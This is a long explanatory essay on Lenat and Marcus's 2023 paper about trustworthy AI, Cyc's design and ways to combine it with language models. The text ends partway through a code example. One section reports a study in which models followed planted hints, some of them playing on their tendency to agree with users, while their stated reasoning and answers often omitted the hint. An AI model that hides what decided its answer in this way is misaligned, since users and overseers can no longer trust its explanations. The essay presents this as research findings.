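# Lenat and Marcus on what language models might learn from Cyc

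## The 2023 paper and its sixteen requirements for a trustworthy AI

*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), by the computer scientist Doug Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, describes what an artificial intelligence would need before people could rely on it where mistakes have serious consequences. Lenat had spent four decades building Cyc, a system that reasons by logic over common-sense knowledge its staff wrote by hand. Marcus has argued for much of his career for combining neural networks with systems of that kind. In the paper they list sixteen capabilities, argue that the chatbots of 2023 lacked most of them, and propose combining such chatbots with Cyc or a similar system.

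Lenat and Marcus had planned a much longer work. In a tribute of September 2023, Marcus recalled that over about a year they wrote nearly 40,000 words, "part science, part oral history". Cyc is proprietary, and Marcus wanted Lenat to explain what had worked in it, what had failed and what he wished he had done differently. Then Marcus became busy with AI policy and Lenat fell ill. Lenat wrote a shorter paper that drew in part on the joint material, and Marcus helped to polish it as "a junior partner". It came out on July 31, 2023, and Lenat died on August 31. They never finished the long manuscript, so Marcus got a much shorter account of Cyc's failures than he had hoped for. He called Cyc neither a success nor a failure, did not expect anyone to replace a language model with it, and thought the field would need a different path to the same goal.

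A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers usually train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Its knowledge is stored in billions of numerical settings, none of which can be read individually as a fact. Symbolic AI instead keeps knowledge as explicit statements, or assertions, in a knowledge base, and a program called the inference engine uses rules to derive new statements from them. Given "countries have borders" and "Andorra is a country", the engine derives "Andorra has borders" and can list the two assertions it used. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, placed Lenat's project in a line from Aristotle and Leibniz and called it a "magnificent experiment", though he had never managed to use it.

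A language model can immediately talk about almost anything, while a symbolic system has only what somebody entered and what follows from it. In *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) grant that language models do very well on tasks that need knowledge of the world. But they write that this knowledge is mostly implicit, and that it is hard to give formal guarantees about when a model will use it.

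### Plausible, but not necessarily correct

According to Lenat and Marcus, the main problem is that developers train language models to produce plausible text, which need not be true. In their best example, a physician got an unexpected answer from ChatGPT and asked for its source. ChatGPT cited an article in the *European Journal of Internal Medicine*. The journal is real, and the named authors had published in it, but the article did not exist. Confabulation and hallucination are the usual words for a fluent statement that is false or has no source. Lawyers had meanwhile been sanctioned for citing six court cases that ChatGPT had made up.

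Other examples are mistakes that no person would make. ChatGPT wrote that Romeo commits suicide at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, but when asked next whether he dies during the play, it answered that there was no way to know. It also gave wrong answers about whether Vladimir Putin believes that cats can breathe and whether skateboard wheels that are not round would work as well as round ones. Hardly anyone writes that cats breathe, because everybody knows that everybody else knows it, so a system that learns from text will seldom be trained on that statement. Lenat and Marcus also complain that models are unstable, citing work in which models' judgments of whether a number was prime changed from one month to the next.

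Lenat and Marcus trace all this to weak knowledge, weak reasoning and the lack of a model of how the world works. In the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's terms, language models have the fast, automatic "System 1" but lack the slow, deliberate "System 2". Lenat had made the same distinction in 2019 in *What AI Can Learn from Romeo & Juliet*, where he suggested "Artificial Animal Intelligences" as a better name for neural networks that recognize patterns.

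The examples show that ChatGPT made these errors, but they are single exchanges, reported without the model version or the number of tries. They don't establish the larger claim that the errors come from missing knowledge and reasoning and will therefore continue. Marcus defended that claim in the tribute, arguing that if one example is patched, "there will inevitably be others of a similar flavor". He may be right, but then fixing an example can never count as evidence against the diagnosis, which can only be tested by measuring error rates on questions chosen in advance.

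### The sixteen requirements

Lenat and Marcus say that any general AI needs sixteen capabilities if people are to trust it where errors have serious consequences. They do not require it to think as people do. They exempt calculators and calendar programs, which lack almost all of these capabilities but which people know how far to trust. The numbering here follows the list in the paper's second section, because a later section gives one item the wrong number.

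Requirements 2 to 5 are kinds of inference. Deduction (2) draws conclusions that must be true if the premises are. Examples include Andorra's borders, arithmetic (if someone enters a room with four people in it, there are now five), and exhaustive search (a chess player tips over the king after seeing that every line of play ends in mate). Deduction also includes distinguishing between failing to show that something is true and showing that it is false. Induction (3) generalizes. Someone who hears that a newly discovered invertebrate, the "dwim", has eight legs and two wings will expect the same of most dwims. Lenat and Marcus also include projection through time under induction. A person who owns a house today probably owned it two years ago and probably will still own it in three years. The probability falls further into the past or future, and it shifts at events such as a divorce.

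Analogy (4) carries an idea from one subject to a distant one. Lenat and Marcus give no example, but a teacher uses analogy when explaining electric current as water in a pipe. Finding such a comparison takes broad knowledge. Abduction (5) is inference to the best explanation. For example, a janitor who finds chairs in a room that look like those from the night before presumes they are the same chairs. Of these four kinds of reasoning, only deduction is safe. Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that the others sometimes mislead, so a system can be trustworthy in this sense and still make mistakes.

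Requirement 7 is fluency with quantifiers, the words for "all" and "some". "Every Swede has a king" and "Every Swede has a mother" have the same grammar and a different logic. First-order logic, the standard formal language for talking about all or some things, brings out the difference by the order of its symbols (∃ means "there is", ∀ means "for every"):

- ∃x ∀y (Swede(y) → King(x, y)): there is one x who is king of every Swede y.
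- ∀y (Swede(y) → ∃x Mother(x, y)): for every Swede y there is some x, perhaps a different one each time, who is y's mother.

If the only Swedes were Anna and Nils, and their mothers were two Danes, Karin and Eva, the second formula would be true. Moving its "there is" to the front, as in the first formula, would make it false, since neither Karin nor Eva is the mother of both. If one x works for everybody, then each person has an x, but the reverse does not follow, and a program that confuses the two will conclude that all Swedes are siblings. Neither formula rules out a second king. Lenat and Marcus leave that to a separate rule that one generally does not have two kings at once. People who have never seen a quantifier read both sentences correctly because they know about monarchies and mothers.

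Modal fluency (8) is the ability to handle phrases such as "hopes that", "believes that", "plans to" and "it is possible that". We can't infer from "Jane believes the bank is open" that the bank is open, but we may be able to infer a good deal about where Jane is going. People can follow several layers of these phrases, as in the paper's "Ukraine hopes that the U.S. believes that Putin plans to...", and a system that drops a layer may treat a hope as a fact. This requirement and the previous one are the main reason Lenat and Marcus reject simpler formal languages. They want higher-order logic, which can also express claims about properties, relations and other statements, although reasoning in it is much slower.

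Most everyday knowledge is default-true, meaning that it holds in normal cases and has exceptions. Swedes have a king, for example, but arguably the king himself does not. Even the rule that each person has an older biological mother must have an exception, or there would already have been infinitely many people. Requirement 9, defeasibility, is the ability to withdraw a conclusion when new information arrives and, in critical uses, to tell whoever received the old answer. Requirement 10, pro and con arguments, is for questions like which college to attend or which car to buy, where there are arguments for each answer. The system should collect the arguments and rank them by rules of thumb, placing recent arguments above stale ones, expert above novice, and constructive above nonconstructive. The argument that at least two of the 367 people in a building must share a birthday is nonconstructive,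 because it does not identify them.

Theory of mind (6) is a working model of the other person. Colleagues can be terse with each other, but a child needs simpler words. When someone is vague, the system has to decide whether to ask for clarification, be vague in return or change the subject. It should keep dated versions of its model of each person instead of overwriting the old one, and it should also have a model of itself, including what it cannot do. Contexts (11) covers statements and advice that hold only in a particular setting. Standing up to cheer is appropriate at a football game but not in a classroom, and the name of Sweden's king depends on the year. Meta-knowledge and meta-reasoning (12) concern the system's ability to reason about its own knowledge and reasoning. It should not present a wild guess as confidently as a well-supported claim. It should also notice when a tactic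 isn't working and be able to explain why it has changed its mind since yesterday.

Under requirement 1, explanation, a person should be able to keep asking "Why is that?" and reach ever more basic knowledge, down to first principles and given facts. Every piece of evidence needs its provenance, the record of where it came from. Lenat and Marcus admit that people seldom hold each other to this standard outside science and grave decisions, such as those about a family member's health. Requirement 13, explicit ethics, starts from principles such as not lying and not causing harm, which soon lead to conflicts, as when a doctor hurts a patient by snapping a dislocated shoulder back into place. Lenat and Marcus do not expect universal agreement on the principles and allow different ones in different contexts, but everyone the AI affects should always be able to inspect the principles it currently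 follows.

The last three requirements are matters of degree. Sufficient speed (14) means about a quarter of a second in conversation, microseconds in some uses, and far longer for a 200-page grant proposal. Sufficient language and embodiment (15) covers both distinguishing a writing pen from a penitentiary and handling physical objects, as far as the job requires. Breadth and depth of knowledge (16) is mostly common sense and everyday models of things like traffic and weather, since an AI can look up plain facts. Lenat and Marcus leave planning, choosing and learning off the list because they regard these as combinations of requirements already on it.

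### Weak points of the list

The list has no measures or pass marks, so two careful people could apply it to the same system and disagree about whether it passed. A system must deduce as deeply as people generally do and be "sufficiently" quick, but Lenat and Marcus name no test for either. They write that language models struggle with most of the sixteen requirements, but they don't score any model on them. The requirements also overlap. Lenat and Marcus say that theory of mind, contexts and the weighing of arguments can all count as meta-reasoning. Requirement 16 partly consists of the other fifteen. Requirement 12 includes making and understanding jokes, yet a footnote gives a sense of humor as an example of something that could be added to the list. Lenat also had a stake in the matter, because he ran the company behind Cyc and the paper credits Cyc with engineering solutions for all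 sixteen requirements.

The case for Cyc depends most on requirement 1, which is open to dispute. People may not need to inspect a system's reasoning before they trust it. Patients take drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials showed that the drugs work. Lenat and Marcus exempt calculators from the requirement, so they evidently accept that a known record over a known range of tasks can be enough. They could reply that a general AI has no known range, and that people can check its reasons when it gets a question unlike any in its record. That reply seems right for rare and grave decisions, but weaker for the many ordinary questions where people can judge the system by counting its errors.

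Inspectable reasoning can also be wrong, and Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that long chains of usually-true steps can lead to false conclusions. If each of ten steps holds 95% of the time, independently of the others, all ten hold only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). A reader who can inspect the chain has a chance to find the doubtful step.

### How the diagnosis stands in late 2026

Some of the evidence against it is older than the paper. In the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "they" means the councilmen, but if "feared" becomes "advocated", it means the demonstrators. In 2010 Hector Levesque, an AI researcher, proposed pairs like this as a test of machine understanding, the Winograd Schema Challenge. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues recall in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) that it then seemed reasonable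 to suppose a program would need a body of common-sense knowledge to pass. Cyc's staff searched texts for such pronouns to find out what knowledge they should write down. At a contest in 2016 no program did much better than chance. Most earlier attempts had relied on annotated knowledge bases, rules or hand-crafted features, according to *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning* (2018), which presented language models as an alternative. In May 2019 a language model reached 72.5% on the standard set of 273 questions, and by November another had passed 90%.

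Marcus co-wrote that history, in which he and his colleagues concluded that success on the test is not a proxy for common-sense reasoning. *Back to Square One* (Elazar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) supported this doubt with measurements. It scored the sentences in pairs, counting a pair as correct only if both answers were right. A program that ignores the switched word gives the same answer twice, so it gets half the single sentences right but none of the pairs. Under this stricter scoring, and without extra training on such questions, popular models did no better than chance. This was a fair objection to the models of 2021, but it does not justify the original assumption that passing the test would require a store of common sense.

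Mathematics is a harder case for the diagnosis, because a plausible answer there is useless unless it is correct. In September 2025, Chaudhri and colleagues still gave basic arithmetic as an example of something people easily do better than chatbots. In October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report full solutions for 63% of the 372 and special cases for another 27%, with three proofs withdrawn and fourteen in need of repair by October 10. On November 20, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models proved the Riemann hypothesis. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, writes that AIs, or people with heavy help from them, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months. Language models no longer lack the capacity for long deductions,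 and requirement 2 was only for deduction as deep as people's.

AI services can get everyday facts wrong. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had seven AI services, including chatbots and search tools, answer common questions from voters. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that in an October sample, 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude erred in one in three answers on voting logistics, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reported that millions of Americans were turning to AI for election information, so errors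 at these rates could reach many voters.

Lenat and Marcus warned of such answers, which are fluent but wrong where mistakes have serious consequences. It is less clear whether the errors have the cause they named. An outdated deadline points to trouble with contexts (11) and with knowing what one does not know (12), and hardly to a lack of common sense. The gap between ChatGPT and Claude suggests that much depends on how a company builds its product. The 151,872 answers in the study contained 1,571,181 citations, about ten per answer. This was a large improvement on inventing journal articles, but answers that listed sources could still be wrong.

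On explanation, the evidence favors Lenat and Marcus. Many models now write out their reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In 2023 VentureBeat's *How LLMs could benefit from a decades long symbolic AI project* called such reasoning shaky and apt to become contradictory under a little probing. It has become far more capable since, but a good chain of thought may still leave out what decided the answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to each of twelve models with published weights, with and without a planted hint. He used six kinds of hint, including some that exploit a model's tendency to agree with its user. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the share in which the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. Earlier work had found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7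 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

In the same study, a keyword count found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning that models wrote before answering, but in about 28.6% of the answers, which are what users normally read. This is more troubling for anyone who wants to rely on a model's explanation. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain, since three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Models' stated reasoning may also be least faithful on multiple-choice questions. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that a model's stated reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to complete the task, but few models need to write anything down to follow a hint.

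Requirement 1 joins two demands, an account of how the system reached its answer and a justification that someone else can check. Mathematics needs only the second. Leech and colleagues note that just ten of OpenAI's proofs came with a summary of the model's attempts, but the rest are no less valid, because a proof's validity depends only on its steps. A medical recommendation seldom has so complete a justification, so it matters more whether the stated reasons were the real ones. One way to ensure that they are is to have a model translate the question into a formal program and let the program compute the answer, so that the visible steps are the ones that produced it. Young credits Lyu and colleagues with a method of this kind, but notes that it fails for open-ended questions that nobody can put into symbols, a limit Lenat had spent forty years trying to overcome.

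## How Cyc stores common sense and reasons with it

Lenat started Cyc in 1984, after two of his earlier programs had stopped producing new ideas. The Automated Mathematician, his doctoral project of 1976, began with 115 mathematical concepts and about 250 rules of thumb. It rediscovered ideas such as prime numbers, then got stuck on trivial arithmetic. EURISKO, which could also invent new rules of thumb, stalled in much the same way. In *Cyc* (2025), a critical history of the project, Yuxi Liu writes that Lenat concluded that a program can keep learning only if it already has a great deal of common sense, which people would have to enter by hand until the program could read for itself. The work began at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas. Wolfram recalls that industry and government had created MCC to counter Japan's "Fifth Generation" computer project. In the mid-1990s Lenat moved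 Cyc into its own company, Cycorp.

### From a sentence to an assertion

Lenat's team first planned to encode encyclopedia articles, but soon turned to what encyclopedias leave out because every reader knows it. Lenat (1995) gave examples in *A Large-Scale Investment in Knowledge Infrastructure*: people have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

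To find such knowledge, Cycorp's ontologists (the staff who write the assertions) look through ordinary text for places where the writer relied on the reader to resolve an ambiguity. Lenat and Marcus give the example of a horse that somebody led into a barn "while its head was still wet", where "its" means the horse's. If "roof" replaces "head", "its" means the barn's. Readers get both right because they know that horses have heads and that barns have roofs but not heads.

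The ontologist then makes each fact as general as possible while keeping it true by default, so "horses have heads" becomes "animals have heads". The ontologist also adds that two horses do not share a head, that a horse keeps the same head for life, and that anything with a head normally has just one, with exceptions such as hydras and the occasional two-headed calf. A software tool helps generalize "different horses don't share a leg" to "different physical objects don't share physical parts" by moving step by step from "horse" to "physical object" and from "leg" to "physical part". The general version still has exceptions, such as two row houses with a common wall. Generalizing further would be a mistake, since many objects share an owner, a price or a country of origin.

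The result goes into Cyc in CycL, a formal language that puts the relation first and marks variables with a question mark. In slightly simplified CycL, the rule that every Canadian province is a subdivision of Canada looks like this:

`(implies (isa ?X CanadianProvince) (geopoliticalSubdivision Canada ?X))`

Another tool shows the ontologist any existing assertion that seems to contradict the new one. Lenat and Marcus consider these conflicts useful, because often both assertions are true but in different settings, such as different years. The ontologist then puts each in its own microtheory, a context within which a set of assertions holds. Jedi exist in the *Star Wars* microtheory but not in the real-world one, so Cyc can answer questions about either without contradiction. Microtheories also inherit assertions from more general ones. The microtheory for Canadian professional hockey inherits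 from those for hockey, Canadian sports and the period since 1900, so nobody has to repeat their contents. Microtheories also make assertions shorter, because those in a microtheory for 2023 need not each begin with "in the year 2023".

Choosing the right microtheory takes skill. Liu quotes a 2010 study of ResearchCyc, a version of Cyc for researchers, in which it could take a trained ontologist several minutes.

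Generalizing saves a lot of work. Suppose someone asks why Bullwinkle the Moose and Mickey Mouse are not the same individual. A list of facts about pairs of individuals would need more than 10²⁰ entries. Rules about kinds, such as "no moose is a mouse", would be fewer, but Lenat and Marcus estimate that the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing would need about a hundred million of them (10,000 × 10,000), or about half that if each pair needs only one. Cycorp instead connected Cyc to the Linnaean classification of species and added a single rule, by which Cyc assumes that any two groups in the classification have no members in common unless one is a special case of the other.

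The rule relies on a complete classification. If nobody had recorded that dogs are a kind of wolf, Cyc would conclude that no dog is a wolf. The rule also suits some subjects better than others. Lenat's 1995 article has a weaker rule for professions, which treats two of them as likely to be independent unless one is a special case of the other, so a doctor can also be a novelist.

### A daughter's first step

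Lenat and Marcus show how Cyc reasons with an example. A person sees their daughter take her first step. Is that person smiling? The situation in logic, with ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", is roughly:

∃p ∃d ∃e (Person(p) ∧ daughter(p, d) ∧ Event(e) ∧ sees(p, e) ∧ action(e, Walking) ∧ performer(e, d) ∧ ¬∃f (Event(f) ∧ action(f, Walking) ∧ performer(f, d) ∧ startsBefore(f, e)))

In one formula, a person p has a daughter d, p sees an event e in which d walks, and there is no earlier event f in which d walked. The formula treats the walk as a separate object, so the ontologist can add a time or place later without redefining "walk". Liu explains the benefit with the sentence "John gave Mary a book". If "gave" is a relation with exactly three slots, for the giver, the receiver and the gift, there is no slot for a time such as "last August".

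Cyc also needs some common sense:

- A1: People love their children.
- A2: Finding out that someone you love has accomplished something significant makes you happy.
- A3: People smile when something makes them happy.
- A4: Taking one's first step is a significant accomplishment.
- A5: People who see an event know who is acting and what the action is.
- A6: A person's daughter is one of their children.

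Each of these has a logical form as well. A1, for instance, is ∀x ∀y ((Person(x) ∧ parent(x, y)) → loves(x, y)).

The engine starts by assuming the opposite of what it is trying to show, namely that p is not smiling during e, and looks for a contradiction. At each step it combines two statements by matching their variables, and it can then use the result in later steps. Lenat and Marcus spell out the beginning and say that about half a dozen more steps follow. Filled in, the argument runs roughly as follows:

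1. People love their daughters (from A6 and A1).
2. So p loves d (from step 1 and the situation).
3. p knows that d is walking (from A5 and the situation).
4. d has accomplished something significant, since she has never walked before (from A4 and the situation).
5. p is happy (from A2 and steps 2 to 4).
6. p is smiling (from A3 and step 5), which contradicts the assumption.

Step 5 has a gap because A5 establishes that the parent knows who is walking, but not that the parent knows this is the first time. A parent who has just come home from a long trip might assume the child had already been walking for a while. Cyc would need another axiom to rule this out, and a reader can tell where it belongs because every step of the reasoning is visible.

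The contradiction shows only that at least one of the statements is false. Lenat and Marcus reject the assumption that p is not smiling because they take the other statements as given, but those are only default-true. The parent may have burst into tears, in which case A3 is the false statement. This is why they say that Cyc produces a strong argument rather than a proof.

### How Cyc avoids slow reasoning

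Even this short argument is hard to find. If ten statements could apply at each of seven steps, there would be ten million possible routes. Cyc has tens of millions of assertions, and Lenat and Marcus estimate that a single step of reasoning from all of them would produce tens of billions of new conclusions. In first-order logic, no program can decide in every case whether one statement follows from others, and the problem is worse in higher-order logic. According to Liu, a system cannot combine an expressive language, fast inference and the ability to reach every valid conclusion.

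Most symbolic systems give up expressiveness. Many store knowledge as triples of two things and a relation between them. This works for "Casey works as an engineer", but Cycorp says "Casey believes that Lara performed the patient examination" is very hard to store this way because it contains one statement inside another. Cyc began with a simpler representation and moved to CycL in the late 1980s.

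Lenat's team spent years looking for one fast method of reasoning over everything CycL can express, and Lenat and Marcus now think there probably isn't one. The team instead separated what Cyc knows from how it reasons. Each assertion has one clean version in CycL, and Cyc can also keep redundant copies in other forms that suit particular kinds of problem. Specialized reasoners work on these copies. Cyc had 20 of these reasoners by 1989 and now has more than 1,100.

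One of Cyc's specialized reasoners handles transitive relations, in which A's relation to B and B's to C imply A's to C. To establish that Austin is in the Milky Way, a general method might have to work through Texas, the United States, North America, the Earth and the Solar System. The specialized reasoner works out and stores every related pair in advance, so it can look up the answer in one step. This takes more storage, since these seven places give 21 pairs. Other reasoners solve sets of linear equations, apply the quadratic formula or balance chemical equations. Cycorp's staff often add a new reasoner after seeing Cyc reach a right answer too slowly. They show human experts the long chain of steps, ask how they avoid it, and program the shortcut.

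When Cyc receives a question, the most efficient reasoner that can make progress works on it first, and then all the reasoners can try what remains. Each reasoner bids on how long it will take, and Cyc interrupts any that exceed their bids. Cyc doesn't call on reasoners that would take too long for the application.

For decades, Cyc also had a general theorem prover as a last resort. This program could in principle work on anything written in CycL, but Lenat reports in a footnote that more than a million queries in a row reached it and timed out. His team quietly turned it off about ten years before the 2023 paper, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

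This seems a sensible engineering decision, but it limits the usefulness of CycL's expressiveness. Staff can write almost anything in CycL, but Cyc can reason well with it only where somebody has built a suitable reasoner. Cyc may fail to find an argument for a statement even when the statement follows from what it has stored. Liu quotes anonymous internet forum posts by former employees who suspected that much of Cyc's output on customer projects came from algorithms hand-written for the purpose. Liu calls such accounts unverified rumors.

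### Exceptions and long arguments

Since nearly everything in Cyc is default-true, it often finds arguments on both sides of a question. Lenat and Marcus imagine Fred, a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria, in the Basque Country. Most Spaniards mainly speak Spanish at home, which suggests that Fred does too. If most residents of Vitoria mainly speak Basque, that suggests he speaks Basque. But few people anywhere speak Basque, so he probably doesn't. Cyc collects all three arguments and ranks the one about Vitoria highest because it is the most specific. In the real Vitoria most people speak Spanish at home, so this argument would give the wrong answer. Ranking the arguments doesn't correct the false premise, but someone who reads the argument can spot it.

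This weighing of arguments also has to keep Cyc's long chains of reasoning reliable. In their abstract, Lenat and Marcus write that "even long arguments" of this kind can be trustworthy and interpretable, and they report that Cyc often produces hundred-step arguments within seconds. If each of 100 steps independently held 99% of the time, all of them would hold about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Cycorp advertises arguments "hundreds or even thousands of steps long", and over 1,000 steps, even 99.9% per step gives about 37%.

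That calculation is too pessimistic in some ways. Many steps in a real chain are arithmetic or classification, which have almost no risk of error. A conclusion can also be true even if the argument for it fails, as when the parent is smiling at the dog. Most importantly, Cyc looks for counter-arguments. If checking for known exceptions raised the reliability of each step from 99% to 99.9%, a 100-step argument would hold about 90% of the time.

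The check only works for exceptions that someone has entered or that Cyc can derive. Liu retells an early case in which Cyc concluded that a bronze statue would still be a statue after melting. Cyc included the fact that bronze stays bronze whether solid or liquid, but nobody had thought to add that a statue has to keep its shape. Lenat's team had also dropped numerical certainty scores by 1989, so Cyc had no score to lower as a chain of reasoning grew longer.

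Lenat and Marcus concede the problem with long chains of reasoning only in the caption to the first-step example. They suggest using a language model as a check and being suspicious of any conclusion that rarely appears in human writing. The defensible part of their claim is that people can inspect a long argument. Whether people should believe the argument depends on how often such arguments are right, and Lenat and Marcus give no figures for that.

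### What it cost

Lenat and Marcus estimate that Cyc took 2,000 person-years of labor, and Liu counts about 30 million assertions. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is four million hours, or about eight minutes per assertion, which is surprisingly quick given the care the horse and barn example required. Lenat's team had once estimated 80 minutes per rule, including testing. At that rate, 30 million assertions would have taken 20,000 person-years.

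Part of the explanation may be that many assertions are easier to write than the one about heads. A lightly trained specialist could fill in up to 100 assertions an hour for a terrorism database that Cycorp built for the US government. Cycorp also says it has automated tools for importing other organizations' classifications, although Lenat and Marcus describe the tens of millions of assertions as written by hand.

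Estimates of how much Cyc cost vary. Liu estimates a total of about $200 million, or nearly $7 per assertion, with the cost of new assertions falling sharply after 2015. The history on Cycorp's website gives $100 million for the first decade alone, but Liu found a total of only $60 million by 2002.

Lenat had expected the work to produce much more. Around 1990 he thought that Cyc would know enough by about 1995 to learn mainly by reading. In 2001 he predicted 100 million assertions by 2007, with help from volunteers on the internet. Neither happened, and in 2023 people were still checking each new assertion by hand.

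### What outsiders could judge

Few people outside Cycorp have been able to test the full system. In 2001 the company released OpenCyc, a free subset containing mainly part of the knowledge base. It last updated OpenCyc in 2012 and withdrew it in 2017, saying that such fragments had led people to confuse OpenCyc with Cyc. ResearchCyc closed in about 2019. Wolfram asked for access several times, and Lenat promised it, but Wolfram never received it. Eventually Lenat told him, "I'm worried you're going to think it's bogus." Marcus says Cyc's biggest problem from an academic point of view is that it is proprietary.

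Liu concludes that Cyc has failed. He found no results for it on public benchmarks, including the Winograd pairs, which the horse and barn sentences closely resemble. He asked Cycorp about benchmarks and got no reply. In 2019, when language models began to do well on the Winograd pairs, Lenat offered to team up with Wolfram on "knocking the Winograd sentence pairs out of the park". Liu also found that most publications about Cyc describe ways of putting knowledge in and few describe uses of it. He quotes a 2015 article in which Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis made a similar complaint, that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc contained or could do.

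Cyc has had paying customers, and Cycorp has survived for three decades. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) described a project at the Cleveland Clinic to let doctors search for patients for clinical studies by typing requests in English. Cycorp now advertises products for hospital operations and supply chains. Liu argues that Cyc's known uses are ordinary ones, such as expert systems and combining databases, that companies like Oracle and IBM also sell products for them, and that nothing shows common sense gave Cyc an advantage. The best evidence against this view is Lenat's 2019 statement that 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer the clinic's questions had been in the knowledge base before the project began. If he is right, Cyc's general knowledge was reusable, but a simpler system might have answered the questions just as well.

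Ken Forbus, an AI researcher at Northwestern University, defends Cyc in an email that Marcus quotes in his tribute. Forbus calls it the first demonstration that symbolic methods can scale to "significant portions of commonsense", and says it is still the most expressive knowledge base. His group has used Cyc's representations for decades, which counts against Liu's view that Cyc had almost no influence outside the project. But Forbus mainly praises how Cyc represents knowledge, which is compatible with Liu's main complaint that nobody has shown how well it performs.

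Wolfram considers logic itself too narrow a foundation. Cyc could record that Mars is a planet in the Solar System, whereas his own rival product, Wolfram|Alpha, calculates how Mars moves. He also saw a use for Cyc's common sense in word problems, such as how many marbles Mary has left after some fall down a drain, but the two companies never tried it. Wolfram suspects that language models could now generate a great many of the statements in Cyc, and he takes their success as strong evidence that common sense doesn't require deep structured logic. The Winograd results support him on the ability to answer everyday questions, but they don't show whether anyone can check the reasoning behind an answer. Wolfram allows that a language model may be less reliable than a symbolic system.

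## Five proposed ways to join Cyc and a language model

Wolfram's suspicion that language models could write much of what Cyc contains is close to one of Lenat and Marcus's proposals. The last part of their paper describes five ways to link a language model with Cyc or a similar system. They admit that Cyc needs help because its knowledge is often not broad or deep enough, it is often too slow, and it handles English less well than a chatbot does. Cyc would contribute explicit knowledge and reasoning that people can check.

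### Cyc as a check on the model

In the first link, Cyc looks for arguments for and against a statement from the language model. If the case against is stronger, the system rejects the statement. Lenat and Marcus also suggest that the two systems play devil's advocate, each explaining the negation of the other's statements. They would be suspicious of any model prediction without a logical argument behind it. The link suits their Romeo example because Cyc needs only a rule or two to conclude that someone who commits suicide during a play dies during it.

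The invented article in the *European Journal of Internal Medicine* is a harder case, because common sense doesn't rule it out. Cyc would find no argument for or against it, just as it would find none for or against a true statement about an obscure enzyme. Accepting everything Cyc couldn't refute would let the article through, but rejecting everything it couldn't support would also discard many true statements. Searching a catalogue of medical journals would show whether the article exists, without any need for common sense. Google's chatbot Bard already offered to run a search after answering but still confabulated, which Lenat and Marcus take as a sign of how hard this kind of integration is.

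### Common sense as training text

The second proposal is to train a language model on millions or billions of default-true statements that Cyc produces by reasoning forward from its knowledge base. The purpose is to supply knowledge that hardly anyone writes down, such as that people believe cats can breathe. Cyc can translate the statements into English itself, using templates whose output Lenat and Marcus call passable.

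Cyc can produce more than enough statements to train a language model, but somebody has to choose which ones are worth training on, and Lenat and Marcus give no method for this. Cyc can work out how many thumbs Lincoln's maternal grandmother's mother had, and do the same for everyone else's ancestors, but a model would learn little from the billionth such statement. Errors would also multiply, since a rule with a missing exception produces a false statement for every case the exception should have covered. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (Tudor, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) raises the related worry that Cyc may amplify unnoticed biases in its axioms if it learns only from its own conclusions.

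Cyc could also filter training text. It would convert each sentence into CycL, then discard the sentence if Cyc inferred it was false, or repair it by adding the missing context. Without the repair, a filter that judged everything by the real-world microtheory would discard fiction such as *Star Wars*. Lenat and Marcus say that Cyc would first need to understand English better.

Other researchers have tested a related idea, training on logic problems that a program generates. In *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus* (2024), Morishita, Morio and colleagues gave existing models extra training on generated multi-step deductions. The models' scores rose by up to 30 points on logical reasoning tests and up to 10 on mathematics and programming tests. *SynLogic* (2025) used 35 kinds of generated logic task for reinforcement learning, in which a program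 checks each answer and rewards the model for correct ones.

So a rule-based program can produce material that improves a model's reasoning. But Morishita and colleagues built their problems from made-up facts so that models would have to deduce the answers instead of recalling them. Their gains are therefore no evidence that billions of true commonsense statements would make a model more truthful, which is the benefit claimed for the second link.

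### The model as an author for Cyc

In the third link, the model receives an English sentence and drafts it in CycL, Cyc repairs the draft, and the result can become a new assertion. Lenat and Marcus report one attempt, by GPT-3, a model from 2020. The sentence asked whether "you" had touched a blue object in the capital of France on September 25, 2022. GPT-3's formula began reasonably, with an object that is blue and located in Paris, and a date with the right day, month and year. It then connected the two like this:

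`(touched ?object ?date)`

In GPT-3's formula, the two slots of "touched" hold the object and the date, which Lenat and Marcus read as a date touching a blue object. The person is missing because GPT-3 wrote nothing for "you". Several relations also have wrong names, or the wrong number or type of slots. The Cyc team had briefly been amazed, thinking the formula might be nearly right.

Swapping one variable would not repair it. If we treat the touch as a separate event, as Cyc does with a child's first step, and make up simple names for the relations, a sound version looks roughly like this:

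```
(thereExists ?touch
  (thereExists ?object
    (and (isa ?touch Touching)
         (doer ?touch Listener)
         (thingTouched ?touch ?object)
         (color ?object Blue)
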